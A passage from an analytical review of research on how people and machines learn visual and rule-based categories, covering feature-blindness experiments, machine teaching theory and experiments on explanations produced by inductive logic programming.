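| Location and colour of one patch | 30 to 55 patches | 17.47% |

The colour group scored 94.40% after 100 practice trials, so the volunteers understood the task and were trying. The segment and patch groups were still guessing after 500 trials. If one of a group's ten volunteers had learned the whole rule while the others guessed, the group's average would have been about 28%.

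People scored at chance on patch size in Experiment 3, where shape was also available, but reached 52.40% in Experiment 5, which removed the shape and added 200 trials. The Experiment 3 result therefore did not show that people cannot learn to use size. The extra trials may also have helped. In a separate control, the researchers restored the shape and showed each picture for three seconds instead of one, and people again learned nothing about size.

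Removing the shape made no such difference for the segment and patch clues. The researchers repeated these conditions with pictures shown for only a tenth of a second and covering a smaller part of the visual field, and nobody learned the categories. In matching experiments that included shapes, people still averaged 57% to 60% on the "both" pictures after 450 trials. People can therefore learn shapes from glimpses too short to move their eyes around the picture, but they did not learn the local features at any exposure length in the study.

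### Naming the feature

In Experiment 6, Malhotra and colleagues again used scattered segments, but they told participants which feature to use and showed them two examples with the feature highlighted. They also tripled the viewing time to three seconds, raised the pay from £4 to £5.30 and raised the possible bonus from £2 to £3. Three new groups of ten people each had one feature to use, either patch location, segment colour or patch size. Only the size group scored above chance, and the results did not differ significantly from those of Experiment 5.

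The amount of practice is uncertain, because the article's results section reports six blocks of 50 trials and its methods section reports ten. If there were six, the people who received help had 200 fewer practice trials than those in Experiment 5, and the shorter practice could have hidden a benefit from the help. At three seconds a picture, the total viewing time was 15 or 25 minutes.

"At chance" is also a weaker claim here than in Experiment 5, because the article shows the averages for Experiment 6 only in a chart. A group's average can also fail to differ significantly from chance when some of its members have learned the rule, so individual scores would be needed to tell whether anyone succeeded. If two people in a group of ten had learned the rule perfectly and the other eight had scored exactly 20%, the average would be 36%, but the scores would vary so much that a standard t-test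 would not find it significantly above chance (t = 1.5, where 2.26 is needed).

What participants were told matters more than either point. To use the segment clue, a person has to know that a segment's colour matters and which colour goes with which category. According to the article's introduction, participants learned "what type of local feature to look for", and the discussion treats the link between colours and categories as something they still had to work out. The experiment also required them to learn that link themselves, because it was meant to separate finding a feature from learning how its values map onto categories.

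The two highlighted examples could have revealed part of the mapping. Someone who learned two of the five colours and their categories from them would score about 60%, by getting all the pictures in those two categories right and guessing a third of the rest correctly. Learning just one colour and its category would bring the score to 40%. Since the groups stayed at chance, the examples probably did not show the categories, or people did not remember them.

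The strongest lesson would have been a complete key to all five categories, such as "red is category 1, blue is category 2". Malhotra and colleagues do not report trying one. The one-minute sheet on chick sexing explained to novices where to look and which outline meant male. An equivalent sheet for the patch experiments would fit on a postcard. Each picture contains at most one of the five key colours, so a person with the key would only have to spot which one is there. The patch rule is just as simple with the right aid, because only one of the five key locations has a patch in every picture. Someone could lay a sheet with holes at those locations over the screen and look for the hole with a colour in it.

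### Unseen, undiscovered or unlearned

The title *Feature blindness* suggests that people cannot see the features, but the pilot study makes this very unlikely for a patch's location, and a whole segment is larger than a patch.

More accurately, people did not discover the features. In Experiment 5, the segment and patch groups failed to find a perfect clue in 500 pictures, each shown for one second, with feedback. Gabrys's students had a similar difficulty with some of the artificial spectrograms.

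Experiment 6 also supports the claim that people could not learn the categories from feedback even when they knew the type of feature. This result holds for groups of ten online volunteers who had three seconds per picture, 300 or 500 trials, and no notes or key. It does not show that people cannot understand or apply the rule. Anyone who reads the article understands it, and the researchers had to understand it to make the pictures. Malhotra and colleagues do not claim that people could never learn to use features other than shape, and they write that much more training might lead some to use patch size.

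### The working-memory explanation

Malhotra and colleagues think the mapping overloaded working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. They suggest that a person could find the key segment colour by memorising all five colours in a picture, comparing them with those in later pictures of the same category and crossing out any that do not recur. With five categories mixed together, that could mean keeping track of 25 colours. Networks do not have this memory limit. The preprint, *Feature blindness* (Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers, 2021), gave this explanation even more weight, and its abstract describes people as "highly constrained by their limited cognitive capacities". The published article's abstract emphasises people's earlier biases and mentions cognitive constraints more generally.

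The scores in Experiment 5 partly fit this account. People did best when a picture had one value to remember and failed when it had five or more. But they scored 98.67% on whole-figure colour and 52.40% on patch size, and both require only one value, so the number of values can't explain that gap. Perhaps five sizes are harder to tell apart than five colours.

A person could also learn the segment colours with much less memory than the researchers' strategy requires. Suppose someone concentrates on category 1 and remembers one colour from a picture in it. That colour has a one in five chance of being the key colour. If it is not, it will be missing from the next picture of category 1 about 76% of the time, because the other four segments take their colours at random from the 15 non-key colours. When it is missing, the person drops it and picks a colour from the new picture.

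On average, this person will find the right colour at about the sixth picture of the category. Each category comes up about once in five trials, so this takes about 30 trials, and learning all five categories one after another would take about 160. The person would need a few more pictures to confirm each colour, but even the shorter version of Experiment 6 had 300 trials. Finding the colour for just one category would raise a person's score to about 40%.

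Someone who knows that segment colour matters can therefore learn the segment rule in 300 trials, even with a limited memory. The people in Experiment 6 may not have thought of a strategy like this. They had to name a category on every trial, which may have led them to try to learn all five at once. They may also have lost track of the colour while dealing with pictures from other categories. A two-minute explanation of the strategy could test the first possibility. The patch rule is harder to learn this way because a picture has dozens of candidates instead of five.

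The researchers correctly predicted the result of Experiment 6 from the working-memory account. On that account, finding the feature is not the main obstacle, so naming it should not help. But naming it would also have had little effect if people had misunderstood the instructions, used a poor strategy or needed more practice. A better test would change only the memory load. Experimenters could use two categories instead of five, figures with two segments instead of five, or a screen that keeps earlier pictures and their categories in view. If people learned the segment rule as soon as the old pictures stayed on the screen, memory would be the likely obstacle, whereas continued failure would need another explanation.

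The blog post *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) discusses a paper in which Bowers and others complain that researchers who compare networks with people rarely test their conclusions severely, with methods likely to expose a flaw. By that standard, Experiment 6 is a fairly severe test of the claim that people fail only because they don't know which feature to look for. It is a much weaker test of the claim that people can't learn the rule even with help, because it left out the help most likely to work.

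### What later work has taken up

The debate about these experiments has mostly been about the networks. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, argued that networks often match people's accuracy by using different features, and cast doubt on them as models of human vision. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, agreed about the mismatch and reported that it was growing as networks became more accurate. In one example, a network recognised a hare partly by the grass around it, while people looked almost exclusively at the animal's head.

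Linsley and Serre blame the networks' training data and goals. They built a game in which people highlight the parts of a picture that identify the object, and networks trained with these highlights came to rely on features more like those people use. The patch experiments suggest that such a change might not last, since the network trained to prefer shape lost that preference when the new categories favoured another clue. The reply does not discuss why people failed in Experiment 6. There seems to be no published repeat of that experiment with a complete key.

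Other studies suggest that results from one set of pictures may not generalise to others. *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning* (2026) compared children with networks and found that how closely they matched depended on the combination of feature, feedback and picture alignment. In the cartoon-bug experiment, Rubruck and colleagues found that people and networks both favoured simple rules.

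People can also learn categories that depend on local features. In *Neural correlates of learned categorical perception of visual stimuli with local features* (2025), 40 of 91 people reached and kept at least 80% accuracy. Four of the 40 were above 80% from the start of the sorting task, apparently because they had learned the categories in an earlier phase, when they judged how different the pictures were from one another and received no feedback.

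## Examples chosen for the wrong learner

People in the patch experiments practised on random variations of each category. A teacher who chooses the examples can often convey a rule with far fewer. Machine teaching is the study of how to choose them. The teacher knows the rule, assumes something about how the learner reasons, and looks for the smallest set of examples that would lead such a learner to the rule. If the assumption is wrong, the chosen examples can teach people less than random ones would.

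### The smallest teaching set

Suppose a machine sorts lines of 1 to 100 millimetres and labels a line "long" if it measures at least 63. The learner knows there is a cut-off but not where it is. Two examples are enough to teach it: a 62-millimetre line labelled "short" and a 63-millimetre line labelled "long", because every other cut-off contradicts one of them. Either line alone would leave dozens of possible cut-offs. A learner who could ask about any line would need up to seven questions, halving the range each time. If lines came up at random, it would take 150 lines on average for both examples to appear.

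The teaching dimension of a family of rules is the smallest number of examples that is enough to identify any rule in the family. For cut-offs on a line, it is two. In *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2011) work out how few examples are needed for rules that require several features at once, such as "large, red and square". The teacher shows two members of the category that have only the required features in common, which rules out all the other features. For each required feature, the teacher then shows a non-member that lacks only that feature. If r of n features are required, this takes r + 2 examples, or n + 1 if all of them are required, since one member is then enough. With six features, the maximum is seven.

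Cakmak and Thomaz compare this with 96 random examples. The larger number comes from a standard bound,

m ≥ (1/ε)(n ln 3 + ln(1/δ)),

where m is the number of examples, ε is the error rate the teacher will tolerate and δ is the tolerated risk of exceeding it. The 3 appears because a rule can require one value of a feature, require the other value or ignore the feature. With n = 6, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 10 × (6.59 + 3.00), or about 96.

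The two numbers measure different things. Seven chosen examples identify the rule exactly, whereas 96 random ones guarantee at most 10% error with 95% probability. The bound of 96 is also very cautious, because six features with two values each allow only 64 different items, and a learner who had seen each item once would know the rule. A fairer comparison is with a learner who chooses which items to ask about and needs at least 10 answers.

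### What the teacher has to assume

These calculations assume that the learner considers only one family of rules, that the right rule belongs to it, and that the learner never misapplies a rule. The machine student used to filter AlphaZero's concepts was also an assumed learner of this sort.

If a learner only adopts rules from a fixed hypothesis space, no teaching set can convey a rule outside it. For example, a learner who considers only single ranges of length cannot learn a category of lines that measure about 20 or about 80 millimetres. Examples at 20 and 80 suggest a range that wrongly includes 50, and if the teacher adds a 50-millimetre line as a non-member, no single range fits. The program in *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations* avoids this problem by assuming that the correct rule is among the learner's candidates. A person's hypothesis space may not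 be fixed, though, because someone who meets a contradiction may think of a new kind of rule.

A teacher can also fail when the right rule is one the learner considers. The lines at 62 and 63 millimetres eliminate every other cut-off, but not the rule "between 63 and 70". A learner who considers ranges as well as cut-offs would also need to see a 100-millimetre line labelled "long".

*Teaching a black-box learner* (Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) proved that a teacher who doesn't know the learner's hypothesis space and can't interact with the learner can do no better than give random examples. With interaction, the teacher can efficiently find a set of examples close to the best one. The lessons on chicks, retinas and chess were fixed in advance, so their designers had to rely on what they already knew or guessed about people.

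Learners also make slips. *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo, 2026) considers a learner who discards every rule that seems to conflict with an example, so one slip can eliminate the right rule for good. If the learner misapplies the right rule to 10% of examples, that rule has only a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of surviving seven examples. Telle and colleagues recommend examples that are easy to check. They asked a small language model, GPT-5-nano, which of five numbers divides a given number. When they picked numbers that the model could check reliably, its error rate was always below 10%, but with less careful choices it was often above 50%. People may slip on different examples than a language model does.

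### Lines close to the boundary

Two examples next to the boundary are the textbook way to teach a cut-off. Patil, Zhu and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, tested a version of this on people. They had 600 online volunteers learn to sort lines by length, with 20 practice lines followed by 60 test lines without feedback. The researchers assigned the volunteers at random to one of four teaching sets:

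- Clump-Near, with the lines of both categories close to the boundary,
- Clump-Far, with the two categories well away from the boundary,
- Spread, with lines at even intervals outwards from the boundary, and
- Random, with random lengths and labels that were sometimes misleading.

The researchers chose the first three sets with a model of how people sort things. In this model, the learner compares a new line with all the remembered examples, and the similarity of two lines falls with the difference d between their lengths, as e^(−cd). Adding the similarities for each category, plus a constant b for irrelevant memories, gives the totals L for "long" and S for "short". The learner then answers "long" with probability

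L^γ / (L^γ + S^γ).

The exponent γ represents memory capacity. A learner with a low γ draws on few memories and often gives the less likely answer, while a learner with a high γ almost always gives the more likely one. Patil and colleagues fitted the model to people's answers in an earlier study and got b = 5.07, c = 2.96 and γ = 4.80. To model a learner with practically unlimited capacity, they multiplied γ by ten.

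Suppose a test line is at 0.8 on a scale where the shortest line is 0, the longest is 1 and the boundary is 0.5. If Clump-Near puts ten short lines at 0.435 and ten long ones at 0.565, the totals are 10.05 for L and 8.46 for S. The unlimited learner will almost certainly answer "long", but the limited learner will do so only about 70% of the time. If the clumps were at 0.2 and 0.8 instead, L would be 15.07 and S would be 6.76, and the limited learner would answer "long" about 98% of the time.

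The table gives the accuracy that the model predicts over the whole test. The category of each test line was partly random, so even a perfect judge could expect only 78.4% accuracy.

| Teaching set | Limited learner | Unlimited learner |
|---|---|---|
| Clump-Far | 75.5% | 78.4% |
| Spread | 73.9% | 78.4% |
| Clump-Near | 60.3% | 78.4% |
| Random | 66.8% | 73.8% |

People resembled the limited learner. They did significantly better with Clump-Far and Spread than with the other two sets, and significantly worse with Clump-Near than with Random. Clump-Near had the worst results even though it was perfect in theory and its labels were never misleading.

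The experiment doesn't show that Clump-Far, the set chosen for the limited learner, is the best one for people. People's scores with Clump-Far and Spread did not differ significantly, and the model had predicted a gap of only 1.6 points. Spread is also perfect for the unlimited learner, for which only the pair of lines nearest the boundary matters. But a teacher who assumed unlimited capacity would have no reason to prefer Spread to Clump-Near, which is the worse set for people.

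People could tell the lines in Clump-Near apart. When Patil and colleagues showed a short and a long one side by side at the end, 97% of people picked the longer. During practice, however, the lines appeared one at a time in different parts of the screen, so people had to compare each line with their memory of earlier ones.

### Confident teachers and unexpected rules

People who choose examples for others make assumptions about the learner too. Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues (2018), in *When teaching breaks down*, showed 20 adults pictures of a machine and five blocks, A to E. The machine lit up whenever B and E were both on top of it, regardless of the other blocks. The adults then chose between 3 and 20 examples (8.2 on average) for someone who knew nothing about the machine. They were confident that their examples would work, with a mean rating of 6.05 out of 7 and none below 5.

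Ten learners saw each teacher's examples, predicted what the machine would do with each of the 31 combinations of blocks, and then explained in words how it worked. Half of the 200 learners made at most one mistake. The others averaged 70.6% correct, which Aboody and colleagues interpret as partial learning because it is above chance. But the machine stays off for 23 of the 31 combinations, so a person who always answered "off" would score 74%.

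The explanations are more informative. Of the 200 learners, 104 gave the right rule and 42 named the wrong blocks. Another 45 thought of a different kind of mechanism, such as the distance between the blocks, or thought the blocks had to spell an English word, as B and E do ("be"). The other nine explanations were uninformative.

To test whether the examples were to blame, the researchers gave them to a computer model that considered a fixed list of rules and assumed the teacher was trying to help. When the list contained only single blocks and pairs joined by "and" or "or", the model identified the rule from the examples of 15 of the 20 teachers. When the list also included mixtures such as "B and either C or E", it did so for only five. Aboody and colleagues conclude that the teachers chose informative examples but did not anticipate how many rules the learners would consider.

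They also write that the teachers did not give enough examples, but three would have been enough for either list. The teacher could show that B and E together turn the machine on, that all the blocks except B leave it off, and that all the blocks except E do too. Under every rule on the lists, adding a block never switches the machine off, so these three examples settle all 31 combinations. The average teacher gave more than twice as many. The mixed rules survived because of which examples the teachers chose, and more of the same sort might not have helped.

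In a second experiment, 200 new learners saw the same examples after a short introduction to two other machines. The first needed one particular block out of three, and the second needed three particular blocks out of six. The introduction encouraged learners to think of combinations of blocks.

| Result | Without introduction | With introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | about 85% | 92% |
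| Right rule | 104 people | 150 people |
| Wrong blocks | 42 people | 39 people |
| Wrong kind of mechanism | 45 people | 7 people |
| Uninformative explanation | 9 people | 4 people |

(The figure of 85% follows from the published scores of the two halves of the first group.)

The introduction almost eliminated answers with the wrong kind of mechanism but hardly changed how many people named the wrong blocks. We would expect this pattern if the introduction had narrowed the learners' hypotheses, whereas greater attention alone should have made both kinds of mistake rarer. However, one of the other machines showed that several blocks can be necessary together, which strongly hinted at the answer. Testing an introduction with machines that each needed a single block would have shown how much the hint contributed.

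### Two peaks mistaken for one

In *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, human learners averaged 18% with chosen lines and 8% with random ones. They probably also had the wrong kind of rule in mind. The program that chose the lines had learned to choose them for a neural network trained only on categories with two typical lengths. The people had no such training, and many seem to have expected a single typical length.

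The scoring was strict. In each of the ten categories, two of the five possible lengths (4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 units) were typical. People rated five test lines from 1 to 5, and Milli and colleagues counted a category as correct only if a person rated the two typical lines above 3 and the other three at 3 or below. Random ratings would get about 3% of categories correct (0.4² × 0.6³), so an average of 18% is well above chance. The best person got 70%, while nobody in the group with random examples got more than 20%.

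The mistaken assumption explains only some of the errors. In four of the ten categories, the two typical lengths are adjacent, such as 8 and 12, so none of the five lengths lies between them. Someone who assumed that a category covered every length from the shorter example to the longer one would get these four categories right and the other six wrong, scoring 40%. The actual average was less than half that. Perhaps people extended the range beyond the examples, or hesitated to give high ratings. Their ratings of individual lines could settle this, because someone who believed in exactly that range would make mistakes only on lines between the two examples.

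The program helped less in a second test, in which 80 people learned categories such as "red" from two pictures. Accuracy on new pictures was 76% with chosen examples and 71% with random ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Milli and colleagues think people paid too much attention to colour.

### Reading the wrong rule from the errors

The pattern of a learner's mistakes often shows what the learner believes, but a low score seldom does. In the block task, for example, two very different beliefs lead to the same score.

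| What the learner believes | Correct answers out of 31 | Combinations the learner gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| B is enough | 23 | B without E |
| The machine never lights up | 23 | B with E |
| B or E is enough | 15 | exactly one of B and E |
| A, B and E are all necessary | 27 | B and E without A |

A researcher can list the rules that people might hold, work out how someone with each rule would answer every test question, and see which rule best fits a person's answers. Suppose people answer against their own rule 5% of the time. If two rules predict different answers to a question, the person's answer favours one rule over the other by 19 to 1. "B is enough" and "the machine never lights up" predict different answers whenever B is present, so two "on" answers to such questions favour the first rule by 361 to 1.

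The next example should be one that the learner's rule gets wrong. Someone who thinks that B is enough should see that B and C leave the machine off. Someone who thinks that the blocks must spell a word should see that A, B and D, which spell "bad", also leave it off. If the diagnosis was right, the learner should then stop making the predicted mistakes when tested on other combinations.

Biederman and Shiffrar's instruction sheet did something similar by steering novices from the size of the bead to its outline.

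This analysis has to treat each person separately. If half the learners follow one rule and the other half follow its opposite, the group's average on every question is close to chance, and a researcher could mistake two firm beliefs for guessing. The list must also include the rules people use. Few researchers would have thought of spelling without reading the learners' explanations.

A better model of the learner can make a failed lesson work. The program in *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations* chose 20 images, shown with highlighting, to teach people to recognise three handwritten Chinese characters. It used a neural network's measure of similarity to predict which images would look alike to people. Learners who saw these images averaged only 46% on the test, while those who saw random images with the same kind of highlighting averaged 59%. Guessing would score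 33%. The fourth image was an unusual version of a character, and most people got it wrong.

The researchers then asked 51 people to group the images by appearance and built a new learner model from their answers. Lessons based on this model raised the average to 65%. The researchers had also used their own estimates of how easy each explanation was to understand instead of the program's, so some of the gain may have come from that. The form of a lesson may also matter. *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) reports that demonstrations are more robust than explanations to differences in how teacher and learner perceive things.

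### Teaching against common mistakes

Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, tested lessons that target common mistakes. Learners predicted the routes of two simulated robots, one of which was a taxi that lost points for every step and for driving through mud. For each practice question, Narayan took the most common wrong route from earlier learners' answers. Where no single route made up most of the errors, Narayan looked for a false belief that would explain most of them, for example that crossing mud loses fewer points than taking two extra steps.

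One group of learners explained what was wrong with these routes and corrected them. A second group explained its own answers, and a third only answered. The groups' final scores did not differ significantly, either immediately or a day later.

With 12 to 14 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, so the result is weak evidence against the method. Everyone in the first group also saw the same wrong routes, including people who would never have made those mistakes. The learner model behind the lesson may not have suited everyone either. In that model, people work out what the robot gains and loses from each feature of the map, but only 15 of the 25 people who gave explanations mostly reasoned this way. Others copied earlier routes or restated the goal.

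A teacher can avoid some of these problems by finding out about each learner during the lesson. *Towards Black-Box Iterative Machine Teaching* (2018) describes a teaching program that gives a machine learner exams to estimate what it knows, then chooses examples accordingly. Liu and colleagues proved that such a learner can improve faster than one without a teacher. The learner can also correct the teacher by reporting what it has understood, as robots do for human teachers in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026). That paper cites a study in which people gave more informative lessons when the robot's statements allowed for the teachers' likely biases.

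Another approach is to show people how to interpret the examples. In *Learning a Doubly-Exponential Number of Concepts From Few Examples*, Sucholutsky, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used only four cartoon aliens to teach 98 people eight invented words for the aliens' features. Each alien either has a feature or lacks it, so four aliens allow 2⁴ = 16 patterns. A learner who doesn't know whether a word means "solid" or "not solid" has trouble telling opposite patterns apart. That leaves eight patterns, one for each word, so fewer aliens would not have been enough.

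One group practised comparing examples, then studied one word at a time and wrote down what they thought it meant. This group labelled new aliens with no mistakes 40% of the time, compared with 20% for people who saw all the words at once and 0.4% for guessing. The first group also spent longer with the four aliens, which may explain part of the difference.

One of the words applied to all four aliens, so the examples alone could not determine its meaning, but 23 of the 48 people in the first group still worked it out. Sucholutsky and colleagues suggest that these people expected the word to describe a feature like those the other words described, not something every alien has. Guesses about the teacher's intentions can therefore make up for missing examples, but they can also mislead. A learner who is wrong about how the teacher chooses examples can lose the benefit of having a teacher,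 as *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) warns about learning programs.

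## Machine-learned rules: lesson order and the limit of complexity

A teacher who can put a rule into words doesn't have to rely on examples alone, but most machine-learning systems can't produce a rule in words. In 1988 the AI pioneer Donald Michie proposed grading learning programs on this ability. A weak learner predicts better as it receives more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols that people can read. An ultra-strong learner produces a rule that, when taught to people, helps them do better than people who studied only the data. Testing for this last grade requires a teaching experiment with a control group, which the lessons on retinas and chess lacked.

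Michie also thought that people could follow only rules within a "human window", which, as *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) explains, depends on how much the brain can store and compute. A table of the best move in every chess position requires no calculation, but it is far too large to memorize. The instruction "try every continuation" is easy to remember but requires far too much calculation.

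Researchers have tested these ideas with inductive logic programming (ILP), a kind of machine learning that produces readable rules. The program receives positive and negative examples and some background knowledge, such as who is whose mother or father. It then looks for rules that, together with the background knowledge, imply all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. From a family tree, it might learn three clauses, given here in words:

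- A is a p of C if A is a p1 of some B who is a p1 of C.
- A is a p1 of B if A is B's father.
- A is a p1 of B if A is B's mother.

The program invented p1, which we call "parent", to define p, which we call "grandparent". The rule is the machine concept, so a lesson that states the rule also states the concept, whereas the slides on retinas may have missed the concept they were meant to teach.

### Easy to apply but hard to find

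In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues tested how well people could use such rules. They recruited 78 students with some training in Prolog, the notation in which such rules are written. Each student saw four rules about family relations, two with the invented term p1 and two without it, and answered seven questions about each rule. Some students saw the words "father" and "mother", while others saw meaningless labels. The averages below are calculated from the published scores.

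| Rule | Clauses without p1 | Clauses with p1 | Average score out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 2 | 3 | 5.7 |
| Grandparent | 4 | 3 | 5.9 |
| Great-grandparent | 8 | 3 | 6.2 |
| Ancestor | 4 | 4 | 4.2 |

The rule for "ancestor" was the hardest even though it is short, probably because it refers to itself (a parent of an ancestor is also an ancestor). A rule's length is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty. But everyone saw the rules in the same order, so practice may have helped with "great-grandparent" and fatigue may have hurt with "ancestor".

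In a second experiment, Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as a made-up chemistry problem. Participants could not learn the relation from examples, but they applied it correctly once they had the program's definition. Had the researchers used only examples, they could have wrongly concluded that people cannot learn this rule. The same mistake is possible with the patch experiments, because nobody in them received the complete key.

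### Correct explanations that did harm

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) report in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* that a correct explanation can also make people perform worse. They taught people the Island Game, a disguised version of noughts and crosses. The game has three islands divided into nine territories, which are marked with resource symbols. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource.

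An ILP program learned how the first player can win. Its rules use pairs. A player has a pair when they hold two places in a winning set of three and the third is empty.

- To win in one move, complete a winning set.
- To win in two, make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. Your opponent can block only one of them.
- To win in three, make a move that gives you one pair. Your opponent has to block it, and you can then win in two.

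Participants took a test of 15 positions, practised on nine others and then took the test again with the positions rotated or mirrored. During practice, everyone chose between two moves and learned which was right. One group also saw text and pictures that explained why, based on the program's rules. The main analysis covered 58 online participants, 29 in each group, who had middling scores on the first test.

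The explanations made no difference to winning in one. For winning in two, the group with explanations did better than the group without them (p = 0.028). For winning in three, the first group's performance fell after the explanations (p = 0.005). Ai and colleagues think that people learned only part of the longer rule. Someone who remembers "make one pair" but forgets the rest will choose many bad moves, and might have done better by trusting their own judgement.

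The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for benefit. For three kinds of position, a cautious threshold would be 0.05/3, or about 0.017, and only the harmful effect meets it. But the reported p-value seems to come from comparing the group with its own earlier performance, whereas harm should mean doing worse than people without explanations. According to the abstract, the group did significantly worse than those people, but the results section gives no separate figure for this comparison. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect of explanations.

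### A limit on search and a limit on cost

Ai and colleagues define the effect of an explanation as

E = C_ex − C,

where C_ex is people's average accuracy on new items after briefly studying the explanation, and C is the average after briefly studying only the examples. An explanation is beneficial if E is positive and harmful if E is negative. They propose two limits that together form a "cognitive window".

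The limit on search concerns the size of the hypothesis space. Suppose a program builds its clauses from p basic terms and m templates, with at most j conditions in each clause. The number of possible rules with n clauses is then at most

mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n).

A group's bound, B, is the largest number of clauses that everyone in the group can grasp. Ai and colleagues conjecture that E < 0 when the hypothesis space is larger than B.

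The Island Game has two basic terms (making a move and counting pairs), four templates and at most two conditions in each clause. Each clause therefore multiplies the number of possible rules by 4 × 2³ = 32. Ai and colleagues estimated a limit of two clauses for online participants and four for a small group of students, based on people's written descriptions of their strategies. These limits bound the number of possible rules at 32² = 1,024 and 32⁴ = 1,048,576.

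| Rule | Clauses | Possible rules | Online participants | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win in two | 2 | 1,024 | within the limit | within the limit |
| Win in three | 7 | about 34 billion | beyond the limit | beyond the limit |

The limit on cost concerns the work of applying a rule in the head. Each symbol that a person has to keep in mind costs 1, so a board costs 10: one for its name and one for each of its nine places. The cost of using rule P to answer question q is

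Cog(P, q) = Σ C(t),

where C(t) is the number of symbols in step t, and the sum runs over all the steps needed to reach the answer. Ai and colleagues conjecture that an explanation cannot help (E ≤ 0) if its rule costs at least as much as a solution that uses the fewest basic terms.

The rule for winning in two saves work. If four places are still empty after the player's move, someone who can only make moves and recognise a win must consider four replies and up to three ways of continuing after each. Checking a board for a win takes 11 units of work, so the total is between 44 and 132. A player using the program's rule counts each side's pairs on one board, and the two counts take only 26 units. The rule for winning in one saves no work because following it just means finding a winning move, which is consistent with the lack of any benefit from that rule.

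These estimates of effort are rough because they treat counting pairs as a single step, even though a player has to look through all the winning sets to do it.

### Predicting failure in advance

The Island Game experiment is weak support for the limit on search, because both estimates of the limit, two and four clauses, came from the same trial. Only one rule was longer than these estimates, and its seven clauses would have exceeded any limit from two to six. The limit also assumes that people search for a rule, but they would not need to if a teacher told them the rule. In this experiment, the explanations described particular positions, so people still had to work out the general rule.

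Within a single game, the formula amounts to counting clauses, but it makes a stronger prediction when the vocabulary changes. With eight basic terms instead of two, each clause would multiply the number of possible rules by 4 × 8³ = 2,048, so a group with a bound of 1,048,576 could manage only one clause instead of four. The formula would be wrong if the group could still manage four.

The main attraction of such a limit is that researchers could measure it on one set of tasks and then predict, before the next experiment, which rules people will fail to learn, rather than call a concept "too alien" after people have failed to learn it. If people learned a rule beyond the limit, the limit would be wrong. If they failed to learn a rule well within it, the lesson would be the more likely cause.

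A limit that had held up in several such tests could also supply u, the starting probability that a concept is unlearnable. If u were 0.7, for example, a failure after teaching with a power of 0.4 would raise the probability to 0.80.

The conjecture predicts only that a brief explanation will do more harm than good. People might still learn to win in three with a hundred practice positions instead of nine, or with no explanation.

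### Merging before sorting

The order of lessons may also change how much a learner has to search. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, taught people to order fruits by weight with a balance scale. One lesson covered merging, which combines two sorted rows into one by repeatedly comparing the lightest fruit left in each. The other covered sorting a jumbled row. A person who can merge can also sort, by merging single fruits into pairs, pairs into fours and so on.

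The researchers conjecture that an earlier lesson helps if it makes the later rule easier to find. An ILP program that already had a rule for merging needed three clauses, drawn from eight terms, to define sorting, while without that rule it needed five clauses, drawn from six terms. The researchers compare 3 ln 8 ≈ 6.2 with 5 ln 6 ≈ 9.0, which is equivalent to comparing 8³ = 512 possibilities with 6⁵ = 7,776.

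They recruited 124 people online and analysed the 79 whose scores on a reasoning test were close to the average. Half learned merging first and half learned sorting first. About half of each group also saw explanations of merging based on the program's rules. Everyone had the same practice and took the sorting test last. Those who had learned merging first sorted significantly better (F = 10.4, p = 0.001).

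Some of this advantage may have come from timing. People who learned sorting first had the merging lesson between their sorting practice and the sorting test, while the others took the test straight after practice. The researchers acknowledge that such position effects are hard to eliminate. A group that did an unrelated task between sorting practice and the test would show how much the delay matters.

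The strategies people used offer some evidence that the merging lesson itself helped. Of the 20 people who learned merging first without explanations, two used something like merge sort at least once during practice and nine did in the test, though nobody had shown them this method. But the researchers highlighted whichever strategy had grown most in use in each group, which exaggerates such changes.

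The explanations had no significant effect on merging or sorting. Ai and colleagues had expected no benefit for merging, because the program's rule contained no shortcut and so exceeded the limit on complexity. The result fits their prediction but is only weak support for it, since a study of this size can easily miss a modest benefit.

### Starting with easy examples

The order of examples within a lesson can matter too. *How Do Humans Teach* (Khan, Zhu and Mutlu, 2011) contrasts teaching that starts with the examples nearest a boundary with teaching that starts with the clearest cases. It cites a study by McCandliss and colleagues in which Japanese listeners learned to tell English r from l better when they heard exaggerated, easy examples first. The researchers used a model of the vocal tract to create a series of sounds between the two. A teacher should therefore try exaggerating a difference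 that people can't hear before giving up on teaching it.

Khan and colleagues watched 31 people teach a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. The robot did not actually learn. Twenty teachers began with the object they thought easiest to grasp and six with the hardest. None began near the boundary, and most later said they had wanted to start with clear examples.

Khan and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for starting this way. Suppose the relevant feature runs from 0 to 1, with the boundary at 1/2, and the teacher shows a positive example at a and a negative one at b. The learner does not know which feature matters, and picks at random a cut-off on any feature that separates the two examples. If c is the total difference between the examples on all the irrelevant features, the learner's expected error is

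R = [(1/2 − b)² + (a − 1/2)² + c] / [2(a − b + c)].

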